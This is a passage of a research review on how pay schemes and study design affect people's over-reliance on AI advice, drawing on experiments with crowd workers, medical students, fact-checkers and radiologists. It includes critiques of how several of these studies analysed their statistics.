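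Researchers often remove extreme decision times, but their rules differ. Lu and colleagues dropped the slowest 5% of decisions. Swaroop and colleagues excluded participants entirely if they took far longer on one puzzle than on the rest or spent less than 3 seconds on at least three puzzles. Dropping slow decisions can remove real deliberation as well as interruptions. Because people take longer when advice conflicts with their own view, dropping slow decisions may also understate the time disagreements take.

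Fast answers are also ambiguous, because the advice may have made the case easy or the person may have stopped trying. Half of the participants in the film-review experiment finished within 176 seconds, including the time to read the instructions, judge 20 reviews totaling more than 5,500 words, and complete a final survey. They cannot have read every review in full. One sentence may be enough to judge some reviews, but these participants had little time to check the AI's advice.

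Swaroop and colleagues report that people who over-relied more also answered faster, which would suggest carelessness. However, the correlations they give, −0.04 and −0.02, are far too weak to be statistically significant in groups of that size, so the figures may be mislabelled. Even a strong correlation would not show whether people followed wrong advice because they were hurrying or finished sooner because they followed the advice.

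Accuracy on cases where the AI is wrong is a better guide than speed alone to whether advice has made the work easier. If people with advice are faster and get these cases right as often as people working alone, it probably has. If they are faster only because they accept the AI's mistakes, they are saving time they would have spent getting the answer right.

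## What fixed pay does to effort and time

Many participants in these experiments receive a fixed fee for the whole session, so they earn more per hour by finishing sooner but nothing extra for correct answers. An hourly wage doesn't reward accuracy either, but it pays for the time that careful work takes.

### A fee for the task or a wage for the hour

Suppose a study pays a fixed £2 and takes 12 minutes to complete carefully, which is £10 an hour. A participant who accepts every recommendation finishes in 6 minutes and earns £20 an hour. If the study paid £10 an hour instead, the same participant would earn £2 for working carefully and £1 for rushing.

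The higher rate matters only if the participant has a use for the minutes saved, such as another paid study that may be available on a crowdsourcing platform. If the participant's time is worth £10 an hour, the six extra minutes of careful work cost £1, on top of the mental effort. If careful work takes *t* extra minutes and mental effort worth *m*, and a minute is worth *v* to the participant, the effort cost under a fixed fee is *m* + *vt*. With a wage of *w* per minute, it is *m* + (*v* − *w*)*t*. A wage equal to the value of the participant's time therefore compensates for the extra minutes but not for the mental effort. Someone on a wage could still accept advice without thinking and take longer to do so.

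An accuracy bonus has to be large to outweigh the lost time. Suppose the £2 study has 20 cases, and the participant would get 16 right with care or 14 by accepting all the advice. Care adds only two right answers, so the bonus would have to be 50 pence per right answer to make up for the lost £1. A participant who got all 20 cases right would then earn £10 in bonuses, five times the fee. The hotel-review experiment, by comparison, paid 12 cents per right answer.

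Fixed pay also affects how well response times measured in the laboratory apply elsewhere. Participants paid a fixed fee have a reason to use any help they get to finish sooner. Salaried staff may not, unless they have a quota to meet or a queue to clear, so the same advice could save them less time.

### How experiments pay

*Incentive-Tuning* (Kaur, Salimzadeh and Gadiraju, 2026) reviewed 97 studies of AI-assisted decisions by crowd workers, published up to November 2023. Of the 88 that described their pay, 47 mentioned both base pay and a bonus. The review counts another 41 that mentioned only base pay, although its other totals imply 36. On either count, at least four in ten of the 88 offered no reward for accuracy. The true share is probably higher, because some bonuses rewarded something else, such as completing a survey.

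Researchers often report a fixed fee as an hourly rate, which can make it look like a wage. One study in the review paid £3.75 per person and described this as £7.09 an hour. That rate assumes the study takes about 32 minutes, so a participant who finished in 16 would have earned twice as much per hour. When a study also offers a bonus, participants can have reasons both to hurry and to take their time. Kovach and colleagues advertised their experiment on guessing ages as taking 40 to 45 minutes, and paid a $6 fee with a chance of winning a $6 bonus. Hurrying would have raised the hourly value of the fee but might have lowered the chance of winning the bonus.

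Only 12 of the 97 studies discussed how pay might have affected their results, and most researchers gave no reason for the amounts they chose. Only five studies discussed how the researchers had explained the pay to participants. These explanations matter because people respond to the pay they expect. In one study, the researchers told participants that at least the top half would receive a $2 bonus, then gave it to everyone.

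### Three ways to pay a prescriber

Wang, Wei and Xue (2024), in *Overcoming Medical Overuse with AI Assistance*, compared a flat fee with two other payment schemes. They recruited 120 medical students in Wuhan, China, and assigned 40 to each scheme. The students answered 20 questions from the bank for China's medical licensing examination. Each question described a patient and listed five drugs, only one of which was right. Students could prescribe one drug or two, so the researchers could measure unnecessary treatment as well as accuracy.

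The experiment used an answer-first design, with recommendations and short explanations from ChatGPT 4.0. The model had answered about 74% of the questions in the question bank correctly. Students did not see their results until the end. A random draw decided whether their first or second choices counted for pay, which gave them a reason to take both seriously.

The schemes paid the following amounts per question, in yuan. To represent the patient's interests, the researchers also made a donation to a charity for children with leukaemia and cancer. The donation was the same under all three schemes.

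| Prescription | Flat fee | Pay per drug | Accuracy pay | Donation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The right drug only | 3 | 2 | 6 | 8 |
| The right drug and a wrong one | 3 | 4 | 4.5 | 6 |
| One wrong drug | 3 | 2 | 1.5 | 2 |
| Two wrong drugs | 3 | 4 | 0 | 0 |

The flat fee gave students no financial reason to be right or to avoid a second drug. Pay per drug rewarded them for prescribing two, whether or not either was right. Accuracy pay rewarded the right drug and penalised any unnecessary one. Under that scheme, adding a second drug with probability *p* of being right gains 4.5*p* yuan on average and costs 1.5 yuan, so it raises expected pay only if *p* is above one third. Students therefore had a financial reason to prescribe both drugs when torn between two, but not when they had one clear favourite.

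| | Flat fee | Pay per drug | Accuracy pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Included the right drug, before advice | 56.3% | 67.3% | 66.1% |
| Included the right drug, after advice | 77.3% | 82.5% | 77.5% |
| Prescribed the right drug only, before advice | 41.1% | 24.3% | 48.3% |
| Prescribed the right drug only, after advice | 64.3% | 45.3% | 69.1% |
| Prescribed two drugs, before advice | 24.3% | 58.1% | 26.0% |
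| Prescribed two drugs, after advice | 16.0% | 42.9% | 9.8% |

Wang and colleagues counted an answer as accurate if it included the right drug. By that measure, students paid per drug and students paid for accuracy both scored about ten points higher than students on the flat fee before they received advice. But the students paid per drug did so largely by prescribing two drugs, which gave them two chances to be right. They prescribed the right drug alone much less often than students on the flat fee. Only the students paid for accuracy made better single prescriptions than the flat-fee group.

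After advice, the difference between the flat fee and accuracy pay disappeared (77.3% against 77.5%). Students on the flat fee still prescribed the right drug alone about five percentage points less often, because they more often added an unnecessary second drug. When students prescribed only one drug, it was right about 77% of the time under either scheme. The advice seems to have made the two groups equally good at picking a drug, but pay still affected what they did when they were unsure.

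### Did the advice replace effort?

One explanation is that students on the flat fee had put little thought into their answers before they saw the AI's advice, and the advice then made up for it. If so, an employer could get the benefits of accuracy pay by giving staff AI advice without changing their salaries. Wang and colleagues similarly conclude that advice under a flat fee can improve accuracy as much as performance-based pay. In their data, advice raised the flat-fee group's accuracy by 21 points, more than the ten-point lead that accuracy pay produced before advice.

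However, the experiment did not measure effort directly, and the main results include no decision times. The early lead of the accuracy-pay group may also have had little to do with pay. These students were about a year further into medical school on average, so they may have known more. When the researchers adjusted for seniority, ability and other characteristics, the lead shrank from 2.0 questions out of 20 to 0.9, which could be due to chance. Accuracy pay also earned students more for their first choices, an average of 4.2 yuan per question against the flat fee of 3 yuan, so any extra effort might have been a response to the higher amount.

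Two groups that get the same advice and often follow it will end up with similar scores, whether they started apart because of effort or knowledge, so the convergence after advice doesn't show which one caused the initial gap either. Knowledge seems at least as likely here, since a student who has never learned which drug treats a certain arrhythmia can't work it out by concentrating. And if the flat fee had made students lazy, one might expect them to have relied on the AI more. They changed their answer to follow it on 49% of questions, compared with 48% under accuracy pay, even though they had more wrong answers to correct.

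The researchers then ran a version with practising doctors, in which separate groups worked with and without AI. According to *Overcoming Medical Overuse with AI Assistance* (2024), an entry in the AEA RCT Registry of economics experiments, the flat fee stayed at 3 yuan but the top rate for accuracy fell from 6 yuan to 4, which made the two schemes more similar in generosity. *AI support reduces unnecessary treatment and improves accuracy*, a trade summary of the version published in 2025, gives the results for 196 doctors. AI advice raised their chance of choosing the best drug by 10 to 13 percentage points, and the gain was largest under accuracy pay, where it had been smallest among the students.

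The evidence fits better with the AI supplying knowledge than with it replacing effort that the flat fee had failed to motivate. If advice mainly replaced effort, the doctors on the flat fee should have gained the most, but their accuracy improved no more than that of doctors with accuracy pay. They did follow the advice slightly more than the others, with a recommendation raising their chance of prescribing the drug in question by 28 points, against about 26 in the group that responded least. Advice also reduced their unnecessary prescriptions the most. According to the summary, however, limited knowledge explained more of the unnecessary prescribing than money did among medical students who did the same task.

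### Why people on fixed pay still try

Students paid per drug chose not to prescribe a second drug on 42% of questions before advice and 57% afterwards, although it would have raised their pay from 2 yuan to 4 and reduced the charity's donation by at most 2. They may have cared about the donation, or they may have disliked prescribing a drug they thought was wrong. Both motives would also have applied under the flat fee, where a right answer earned the student nothing extra but gave the charity 6 yuan more than a wrong one. With no donation, the flat-fee group might have done worse.

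Participants in the experiments by Marcoccia and colleagues could save effort even more easily, by answering "I don't know" or leaving the box blank. The questions were about obscure visual details in films, such as the colour of a cartoon turtle. Participants on a flat fee of 30 pence lost no money by declining to answer. Yet without AI they declined only 17% to 44% of the questions, depending on the experiment, and when they could ask an AI for advice, they declined 6% or less. In the two experiments that report the number of requests, they asked for advice on more than five of the six questions, although asking and reading the reply must have taken longer than leaving a blank.

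People on the flat fee were not trying to finish as fast as possible. Some may have feared that a researcher would reject a form full of blanks, but others probably just wanted to give an answer. Their effort did not make them more accurate, because the researchers had picked questions that the AI usually got wrong. Across the experiments, they got 27.5% of the questions right without AI and 9.2% with it. The fee did not reward them for getting an answer or for checking it, yet they took the trouble to get one and apparently did not check it.

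In *Give Me a Choice*, Faas, Bergs and colleagues (2024) tested whether motivation affects how long people take to decide. They paid 274 people £6.32 each to oversee a simulated delivery drone. Participants watched ten 40-second videos. Each video ended in an emergency, such as a low battery or a nearby tree, and participants then had up to seven seconds to choose what the drone should do. The screen listed six actions, and the AI left all six available or greyed out all but four, two or one, depending on the participant's group. The researchers timed each decision from the moment the actions appeared.

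Among people with at least two actions to choose from, those who enjoyed the task more took longer to decide, by about 0.10 seconds for each point on a seven-point scale. Those who found the work more meaningful took about 0.07 seconds longer per point. These differences are small, since decisions in the first round took around four seconds. Neither enjoyment nor meaning was associated with better decisions. People who felt more in control chose better, by about five percentage points for each point on the scale, but did not take longer.

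These correlations do not show that motivation made people take more time. Thinking longer about a decision might instead have made people feel that the work was worthwhile. The experiment is also a weak test of whether motivated people take their time despite a fixed fee, because participants had almost nothing to gain by deciding faster. The ten decisions could take at most 70 seconds in total, while a session typically lasted 40 minutes. The researchers had also planned to exclude anyone who finished in under 15 minutes, though nobody did.

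The drone experiment suggests that the form of AI support can affect people's reasons for making an effort when their pay is fixed. People with only one available action decided faster and more accurately than people with two or six, because that action was always the right one. But they found the work less meaningful, and this difference grew over the session. They enjoyed the task no less, however, and ten decisions are too few to show how doing the job every day would affect someone.

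Pay may still matter. Marcoccia and colleagues cite a 1999 review by Colin Camerer and Robin Hogarth for the general point that people put more effort and care into a task when they have incentives. More effort improves accuracy only if the person has the knowledge or information to make use of it.

### Direct comparisons of pay

Few experiments have randomly assigned people to fixed pay or accuracy pay while giving them AI advice, and fewer report how long people took. Several well-known experiments on pay made different comparisons. For example, the comparison group in the experiment by Holstein and colleagues already had an accuracy bonus, and Shaw and Nave combined their bonus with feedback. Marcoccia and colleagues did compare a flat fee with a scheme that added 10 cents for each right answer and deducted 10 cents for each wrong one. People paid for accuracy asked for advice on fewer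 questions, 4.9 instead of 5.4 in one experiment and 4.5 instead of 5.3 in another. This suggests they relied more on their own memory or looked elsewhere, but the results don't include response times.

*Human-AI Complementarity*, the Google DeepMind study of fact-checking, compares hourly pay with and without a bonus. Some groups of raters could earn a bonus that doubled their hourly pay if they completed at least six ratings and got at least 80% right. The figures below cover sentences on which the AI had low confidence.

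| | Correct, hourly pay only | Correct, hourly pay and bonus |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 67.3% | 68.9% |
| Search results and quotations found by the AI | 73.3% | 72.4% |

The bonus made no significant difference to accuracy in either row, but raters who could earn it seem to have taken more care, working more slowly by a similar amount with and without the AI's help. Accuracy may have stayed the same partly because the bonus was all-or-nothing, which gives little incentive to raters who expect to fall short of the 80% threshold or are sure to reach it. The groups with both AI help and a bonus worked a week after the others, so the comparison is not perfectly controlled.

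Raters gained 6.0 points from AI help without the bonus and 3.5 points with it, and only the first gain was statistically significant. The medical students similarly gained 21 points from advice under the flat fee and 11 under accuracy pay. Experiments with fixed pay may therefore overstate how much AI helps, if unaided participants would have done better with an incentive to be accurate. However, the doctors' results point the other way, and the difference between the raters' two gains could easily be due to chance.

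Extra time doesn't always mean useful effort. In an image task described in *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns* (2025), participants took an average of 14 seconds per answer. Each additional 10 seconds on a first answer was associated with a 2.2-point drop in accuracy, even when the researchers compared answers by the same person and controlled for how much the image had been blurred. People presumably spent more time on the images they found hardest and still got many of them wrong, so thinking longer probably didn't cause the mistakes. Longer response times under accuracy pay would therefore show useful effort only if answers also improved.

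*How Incentives affect physicians’ AI-assisted Decision Making* (AEA RCT Registry, 2026) describes a larger, planned field experiment with doctors in China's online healthcare market. The experiment will vary both AI information and incentives, and is due to finish in December 2027.

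## Does paying for accuracy reduce over-reliance?

Paying people for right answers reduced over-reliance in some experiments but not in others. Even where it helped, people still followed many wrong recommendations. The acceptance rule predicts that people will be more demanding about advice when right answers pay more, and in the maze experiments they were. But someone who wrongly believes the AI is reliable can follow bad advice however much they want the right answer.

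### Gaining or losing ten cents

Marcoccia and colleagues ran five experiments in which 3,132 people answered questions about films. They varied pay in three of the experiments, which had 2,508 participants. The six questions were about details that online text rarely mentions, so that the AI model, Step 3.5 Flash, would almost always invent a wrong answer. About half of the participants had access to its advice. Some people in each half received only a flat fee, while others also gained 10 cents for each right answer and lost 10 cents for each wrong one. Answering "I don't know" or leaving a question blank had no effect on pay.

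In one experiment, participants read the payment rule once, before they started, and rated their confidence in each answer. In another, they saw a reminder of the rule with every question and did not rate their confidence. The last experiment kept the reminders but showed the AI's answer automatically instead of on request.

| Experiment | AI advice | Right, flat fee | Right, accuracy pay | Wrong, flat fee | Wrong, accuracy pay |
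|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule stated once | None | 28% | 33% | 55% | 46% |
| Rule stated once | On request | 10% | 17% | 89% | 81% |
| Reminders | None | 28% | 27% | 40% | 32% |
| Reminders | On request | 11% | 16% | 87% | 76% |
| Reminders | None | 27% | 27% | 38% | 34% |
| Reminders | Automatic | 7% | 14% | 92% | 79% |

(The remaining answers were blank or "I don't know". The last two columns are what is left after subtracting these and the right answers.)

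Paying for accuracy significantly increased the share of right answers among people with AI in all three experiments. But even with this pay, they were right little more than half as often as people who had the same pay and no AI. With the reminders, pay also led people with AI to admit more often that they didn't know, on 7% or 8% of questions instead of 1% or 2%. The data did not support the researchers' prediction that pay would have less effect on these admissions when AI was available.

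When paid for accuracy, people asked for advice on an average of 0.5 to 0.75 fewer questions out of six, which can explain only part of their gain in accuracy. If they had answered those questions as well as participants without AI did, their overall accuracy would have risen by about 2 points, less than half of the actual gain. They probably also rejected more of the advice they saw. The experiment with automatic advice supports this, because accuracy rose by 7 points even though everyone saw the AI's answer. Some people may instead have looked up answers elsewhere, which the researchers did not record, but then pay would probably have helped people without AI too, and it did so in only one experiment.

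The confidence ratings may explain why pay did not help more. People with AI and accuracy pay rated their confidence at 74 out of 100 on average. Someone who is 74% sure of an answer expects to gain about 5 cents by giving it, so answering was sensible given what they believed. But these participants lost about 6 cents per question on average, and would have been nearly 40 cents better off leaving all six questions blank. A larger reward would have helped only if it had led them to question their confidence.

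### A bonus that doubled raters' pay

In the fact-checking study *Human-AI Complementarity*, the chance to double their hourly pay neither made raters significantly more accurate nor reduced their over-reliance.

One group of raters saw the AI's search results, quotations, reasoning and verdict on each sentence, but not its confidence. When the verdict was wrong, these raters did significantly worse than raters without AI, whether or not they could earn the bonus. Based on the reported odds, they got roughly 40% of these sentences right with or without it. On the same sentences, the bonus seems to have raised the accuracy of raters without AI from 61% to 67% (p = 0.049). The incentive to be careful apparently helped people who worked alone, but not those who had read a wrong verdict and the reasons for it.

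Hiding the AI's verdict and reasoning reduced over-reliance more than paying a bonus for accuracy did. On the sentences the AI got wrong, raters who saw only its search results and quotations did about as well as unaided raters, with or without the bonus. They still benefited from the AI's research but couldn't copy its verdict.

### Pay that made people follow more advice

*Raising the Stakes* (Haduong and Smith, 2024) tested whether the fear of losing money would make people use advice better. Participants judged whether 16 hotel reviews were genuine, saw an AI's verdict and could then change their answer. The AI was wrong on half of the reviews. Some people expected fixed pay for the task, while others could also keep a bonus that shrank with each mistake. A mistake cost 80 cents out of a possible $2 on eight of the reviews, and 10 cents out of a possible $1 on the other eight.

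The researchers rejected about three quarters of submissions for reasons such as inattention or using AI to write answers, leaving 85 people in one experiment and 76 in another. In the first experiment, people facing an 80-cent loss switched to right advice more often than people on fixed pay, and resisted wrong advice about equally often. People facing a 10-cent loss resisted wrong advice less often. So neither loss reduced over-reliance compared with fixed pay, and the smaller one seems to have increased it.

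Haduong and Smith nevertheless conclude that pressure can reduce over-reliance, partly because they count more switching to correct advice as less over-reliance. By the standard definition, such switching means less under-reliance. The kind of pay also made no difference to accuracy, which was 48% with fixed pay and 49% with the shrinking bonus. The reported effect sizes are tiny, about 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is hard to reconcile with statistically significant results in groups this small.

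In the second experiment, the AI highlighted the words behind its verdict. The 80-cent loss no longer made people switch to correct advice significantly more often, and people facing the 10-cent loss again resisted wrong advice less often than people on fixed pay.

A much larger experiment also found that incentives can increase reliance. *Incentives, Framing, and Reliance on Algorithmic Advice* (Greiner, Grünwald and colleagues, 2024) asked almost 1,500 people to estimate prices with an algorithm's help. People relied on the algorithm more when their pay depended on their own performance, or on a contest with others, than when it was fixed. An earlier summary, *Incentives, Framing, and Trust in AI*, contrasts this with experiments from 1986 and 1990, in which incentives seemed to make people work hard on their own answers when they would have done better using the algorithm.

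The acceptance rule can explain why pay sometimes increases reliance if it includes the satisfaction of solving a case oneself. If this satisfaction is worth *s* to the person, they will accept advice when *p* ≥ *h* + (*s* − *c*)/(*g* + *b*), where *p* and *h* are the chances that the AI and the person are right, *c* is the effort cost, and *g* and *b* are the reward and penalty. The table shows the result for someone who would be right 80% of the time alone and faces no penalty.

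| Reward for a right answer | Effort outweighs satisfaction by 1 penny | Satisfaction outweighs effort by 1 penny |
|---|---|---|
| 6 pence | Accepts an AI that is right at least 63% of the time | Accepts an AI that is right at least 97% of the time |
| 20 pence | At least 75% | At least 85% |

With a larger reward, both people judge the advice more by its accuracy. The person who accepted advice to save effort now accepts less of it, and the person who resisted it out of pride or enjoyment of the work accepts more. Paying for accuracy should therefore reduce both over-reliance and under-reliance, provided people know how accurate they and the AI are.

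### A bonus for solving the case oneself

Holstein and colleagues instead paid people extra for finding the right answer themselves. If this bonus is *k*, accepting advice is worthwhile when *p* ≥ *h* + (*kh* − *c*)/(*g* + *b*). A bonus of *c*/*h* cancels the effect of effort. For someone who is right 80% of the time (*h* = 0.8) and whose effort is worth 1 penny (*c* = 1), that is 1.25 pence. A larger bonus makes people solve cases they should leave to the AI.

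The researchers gave 180 people five minutes to label 30 photographs distorted with visual noise. The AI suggested one of 16 labels and showed its confidence in four bands, from very low to very high. Participants could accept the suggestion or label the photo themselves, which hid the suggestion and showed all 16 labels. The AI was right on half of the photos. Compared with people who had labelled the photos for an earlier dataset, it did better on ten, worse on ten, and about the same on ten.

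Each group had 60 people, who could earn up to £1.80 for right answers on top of a £1 fee.

| Group | Right answer accepted from the AI | Right answer after choosing to solve |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison | 6 pence | 6 pence |
| Uniform bonus | 3 pence | 6 pence |
| Targeted bonus, AI unsure | 3 pence | 9 pence |
| Targeted bonus, AI confident | 3 pence | 3 pence |

Both bonuses made people much less likely to accept the AI's suggestion directly.

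| | Comparison | Uniform bonus | Targeted bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted the suggestion, all photos | 50.5% | 13.0% | 19.9% |
| Accepted it where people usually do better | 22.1% | 15.4% | 13.1% |
| Accepted it where the AI does better | 73.4% | 29.7% | 52.3% |
| Chose to solve but gave the AI's answer | 17.3% | 45.4% | 31.8% |
| Correct answers | 64.3% | 63.2% | 65.3% |
| Photos finished, out of 30 | 25.4 | 26.9 | 23.6 |

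The figures for all photos overstate the reduction in over-reliance because they include correct suggestions as well as wrong ones. On photos where people usually do better than the AI, acceptance was already low and fell by only 7 to 9 points. Acceptance fell most on photos where the AI does better and people would usually have been right to accept its suggestion.

Many participants also seem to have collected the bonus by choosing to solve a photo and then giving the AI's answer. With the uniform bonus, this doubled the reward for a correct suggestion and took only an extra click or two. One participant wrote that if they were fairly sure and the AI agreed, they would "go ahead and take the additional bonus payment". People who solve a photo honestly will often agree with the AI, so matching answers alone don't prove copying. But on the photos where the AI does better, people with the uniform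 bonus accepted only 30% of suggestions and still got 84% right. Earlier labellers had found these photos hard, so participants must have used many of the suggestions they had officially declined.

If the copying rates are shares of all photos, participants either accepted the AI's answer directly or copied it on about 68% of photos in the comparison group, 58% with the uniform bonus and 52% with the targeted one. The bonuses reduced this total much less than they reduced direct acceptance. A bonus paid only for correcting a wrong suggestion would have removed the reason to copy, but it might have encouraged people to guess that the AI was wrong.

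The uniform bonus was also too generous. The researchers set it so that someone who solved every photo would expect to earn as much as someone who accepted every suggestion. They assumed that solving a photo takes 20 seconds, so a person could solve 15 in the time available, get half right and earn 45 pence. But participants with this bonus took only about 11 seconds per photo. At that speed, someone who solved every photo and got half right would earn about 81 pence, compared with 45 pence for accepting all 30 suggestions.

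The targeted bonus produced the highest accuracy, but people who received it finished the fewest photos and reported a heavier mental load than the comparison group. Multiplying accuracy by photos finished gives about 15.4 right answers per person with the targeted bonus, 16.3 in the comparison group and 17.0 with the uniform bonus. An organisation with a long queue of cases might therefore get fewer right answers per hour with the targeted bonus. However, the difference in photos finished between the targeted and comparison groups could be due to chance.

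### How the weighting affects these results

Holstein and colleagues report that both changes in accuracy were highly significant, but the experiment was too small to support this. They describe the targeted bonus's effect on accuracy as *d* = 0.09, meaning the groups' averages differed by 9% of the typical spread between individuals. With *n* people in each of two groups, the usual test statistic is about *t* = *d* × √(*n*/2), and a value above 2 normally counts as significant. With 60 people per group, *t* would be about 0.5, but they report 5.04.

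The likely explanation is the way the researchers weighted participants. A person's score is a more reliable measure of their accuracy when they finish more photos, so the researchers weighted each person by *n*/[*p*(1 − *p*)], where *n* is now the number of photos the person finished and *p* is the share they got right. A typical person, who finished 24 or 25 photos and got 65% right, has a weight of about 107. If the software treated these weights as numbers of people, it would count 60 participants as about 6,400, and the formula would give *t* = 0.087 × √3,200, or about 4.9, which is close to the reported value.

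Such weights can give a better average, but they don't increase the number of participants. By an ordinary calculation, the targeted bonus's effect on accuracy could range from a loss of about 3 points to a gain of about 5. The uniform bonus's apparent harm could also be due to chance, as could the most encouraging result, a rise from 50% to 57% with the targeted bonus on photos where people usually do better than the AI. The falls in acceptance are much larger, and their effect sizes would give *t* values of about 9 and 7 even with 60 people per group.

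The weighting may also have exaggerated those falls. For acceptance, *p* is the share of suggestions a person accepted, so the formula gives the most weight to people who accepted almost none or almost all. Suppose two people each finish 25 photos, and one accepts one suggestion while the other accepts 12. Their simple average is 26%, but the weighted average is only 10%, because the first person's weight is 651 and the second person's is 100. The researchers capped the most extreme weights, which would reduce this distortion but not remove it.

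There are signs of this problem in the published figures. The three types of photo were equally common, but the targeted group's acceptance rates for the three types average about 33%, while the reported rate for all photos is 19.9%. The same calculation gives 21% for the uniform bonus and 48% for the comparison group. These averages are rough because the rates for each type are also weighted. The bonuses almost certainly reduced direct acceptance, but probably by less than the reported overall rates suggest.

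### Why the results differ

The form of the reward may explain why pay worked in some experiments and not in others, but its size does not. Ten cents per answer changed people's behavior on film questions, where they gained or lost money on every answer. Fact-checkers had the chance to double their hourly wage through an all-or-nothing bonus, but they still followed wrong AI verdicts.

Reminding people of the reward had mixed effects. In the film experiments with advice on request, people with AI gained no more accuracy from pay when they saw a reminder with each question than when they read the payment rule once, but they became more willing to leave a question unanswered. However, this compares separate experiments, and the removal of the confidence ratings may also have affected their answers.

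The effect of paying for accuracy probably depends most on whether people can recognise the AI's mistakes. In the mazes, people could find mistakes by checking, so a higher reward gave them a reason to check. Participants judging hotel reviews had little to check and did no better than chance. The medical students in the experiment by Wang and colleagues may also have lacked the knowledge to recognise mistakes, which could explain why paying for accuracy barely changed how often they followed the AI.

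Feedback can help people who cannot recognise individual mistakes, and it may partly explain why Shaw and Nave's participants rejected wrong advice about twice as often when they had both feedback and a bonus. Haduong and Smith withheld feedback, so their participants could not learn that the AI was wrong on half of the reviews. In the film experiments, a few questions with feedback would have shown that the AI was nearly useless.

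### Effort, deference or misplaced trust

The photo experiment supports the view that people follow advice to save effort. With the targeted bonus, participants accepted the AI's suggestion on 10% of the photos that carried a bonus and 45% of the rest. Someone who accepted advice out of habit would have accepted it equally often on both. But the bonus appeared only when the AI was unsure, which was also a good reason to reject the suggestion, and Holstein and colleagues do not report how often the comparison group accepted suggestions on the same photos. The copying is clearer evidence, because people who chose to solve a photo only to collect the bonus were plainly weighing money against effort.

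The fact-checking results fit better with the view that people defer without thinking. Raters with a bonus still followed wrong verdicts that came with reasons, even though they worked more slowly and could search the web for evidence. Their slower work suggests effort, so a lack of effort doesn't obviously explain their mistakes. They may instead have read the AI's reasons carefully and found them convincing.

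Marcoccia and colleagues suggest that a fluent answer lowers the point at which people feel they know enough to respond. This would explain why people with AI were so confident and so rarely answered "I don't know", even when wrong answers cost them money. But misplaced trust in the AI would have the same effect. People used to chatbots that are usually right had no particular reason to expect this one to fail on almost every question, and they would not have discovered its errors by thinking harder about a film they barely remembered.

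Measuring what people believe about the AI would help separate these explanations. Chupak, Loeb and Makowsky (2026), in *Human Reliance on AI Recommendations Under Time Constraints and Varying Financial Incentives*, registered an experiment that measures these beliefs. They plan to recruit 400 participants and finish collecting data in October 2026. Participants count objects in images and earn 25 cents for each right answer, with a penalty of 12.5, 25 or 37.5 cents for each wrong one. The AI is right two thirds of the time, so following it earns an average of 12.5, 8.3 or 4.2 cents per image, depending on the penalty.

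The researchers planned to ask participants to estimate the AI's accuracy and how many images they got right themselves. They also planned to record separately whether people look at a recommendation and whether they use it. If most of the over-reliance comes from people who overestimate the AI's accuracy, misplaced trust would be the better explanation. If people follow the AI even though they know they would do better alone, and do so less as the penalty rises, they are probably saving effort.

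## Do the results hold for professionals and over longer use?

Most participants in these experiments had never done the task before and would not do it again, so sceptics doubt that the results apply to doctors or recruiters, who make the same kind of decision every day.

### The case for doubt

Professionals may be much better at noticing a model's mistakes on familiar cases than lay people are on hotel reviews. Online participants lose little by being wrong, and they seldom find out which of their answers were right, so they can't learn when to distrust the AI. Researchers often plant mistakes in the AI's advice, which makes bad advice unusually common.

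Almost all the experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed had lay participants, and five of the 22 were about leisure, sport or the arts. Raees, Khan and colleagues argue in *Do People Appropriately Rely on AI-Advice?* (2026) that research on reliance largely overlooks the need to reproduce realistic decisions. Even experiments with professionals can be artificial. Dell'Acqua's recruiters, for example, had to choose software staff by mathematical ability alone.

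These features bias the results in different directions. Frequent mistakes increase the total harm from bad advice, but they may also make people more cautious.

The length of a session may also matter. Zhang, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Is Overreliance on AI Provoked by Study Design?*, suspected that long runs of similar cases make people complacent. They had 47 participants read 50 short biographies and pick each person's occupation from five options, with a model's prediction shown above the text. Some participants did all 50 in one sitting, while others did five at a time with at least an hour between sessions. Each block of five contained one wrong prediction, so the researchers could track over-reliance throughout.

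In the single sitting, the trend line for over-reliance rose from about 47% in the first block to 60% in the last, while time per biography fell from about 24 seconds to 10. Practice could explain why people read faster, but not why they accepted more wrong predictions.

Shorter sessions did not clearly reduce over-reliance. One analysis found more over-reliance in the short sessions, but a comparison of individual participants found no significant difference. Participants complained about the number of sessions, so the short ones may have been just as tiresome. People may also trust an AI more the longer they use it, however the work is divided. In that case, over-reliance could be worse in a job than in an experiment. The study had only about 12 people in each group, which is too few to settle the question.

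The 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues found no significant difference in human-AI synergy between types of participant, but this is weak evidence that professionals behave like everyone else. The analysis compares experts on some tasks with lay people on others, so the tasks and the AIs differ as well as the people. Experts could be better at judging advice and still show no more synergy if researchers had also given them stronger AIs. Experiments on professionals doing their own work are a better test.

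### Radiologists reading chest X-rays

*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 227 professional radiologists, about 60% of whom had used AI in radiology before. They read chest X-rays of real patients from Stanford's hospitals, on an interface like the one they normally use. For each patient, they estimated the probability of various conditions and recommended whether to follow up. An AI model called CheXpert gave its own probabilities. The main results cover two broad categories: cloudy areas in the lungs, and abnormalities in the middle of the chest, including the heart.

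The radiologists worked with the X-ray alone, with the AI's probabilities added, with the patient's clinical history added, or with both. The AI never saw the history. Radiologists are expensive to hire and vary a lot in skill, so the researchers compared each radiologist's work under different conditions. They did this in three ways:

- 159 radiologists read 60 patients each, 15 under each condition, in random order.
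- 33 read the same 60 patients under all four conditions, in four sessions at least two weeks apart, so that they would forget the earlier predictions.
- 35 read 50 patients without the AI and then read them again with it.

Most chest conditions have no definitive test, so the researchers set a standard by averaging the estimates of five experienced chest specialists and counting a condition as present if the average was above 50%. "Error" below is the gap between a radiologist's probability estimate and that verdict, on a scale from 0 to 1.

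| Information added to the X-ray | Change in error (95% interval) | Change in seconds per patient (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| AI predictions | +0.003 (−0.005 to 0.011) | +5.9 (1.3 to 10.5) |
| Clinical history | −0.009 (−0.017 to −0.001) | +8.1 (3.2 to 13.1) |

(With the X-ray alone, the average error was 0.226 and the average time 154 seconds. The times count active work on each patient, with any AI prediction available from the start, and leave out the third group.)

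When radiologists could see the AI's predictions, their own estimates moved about 18% closer to the AI's, but their accuracy did not improve on average and they read about 4% more slowly. The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, so most of them would have done better by copying it.

The average combines gains on some cases with losses on others. Radiologists did better with the AI when it predicted with confidence that a condition was absent, and worse when its prediction was uncertain. They also did better on cases where they would have been unsure on their own, and worse on cases where they would have confidently ruled a condition out.

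### Why accurate predictions did not help

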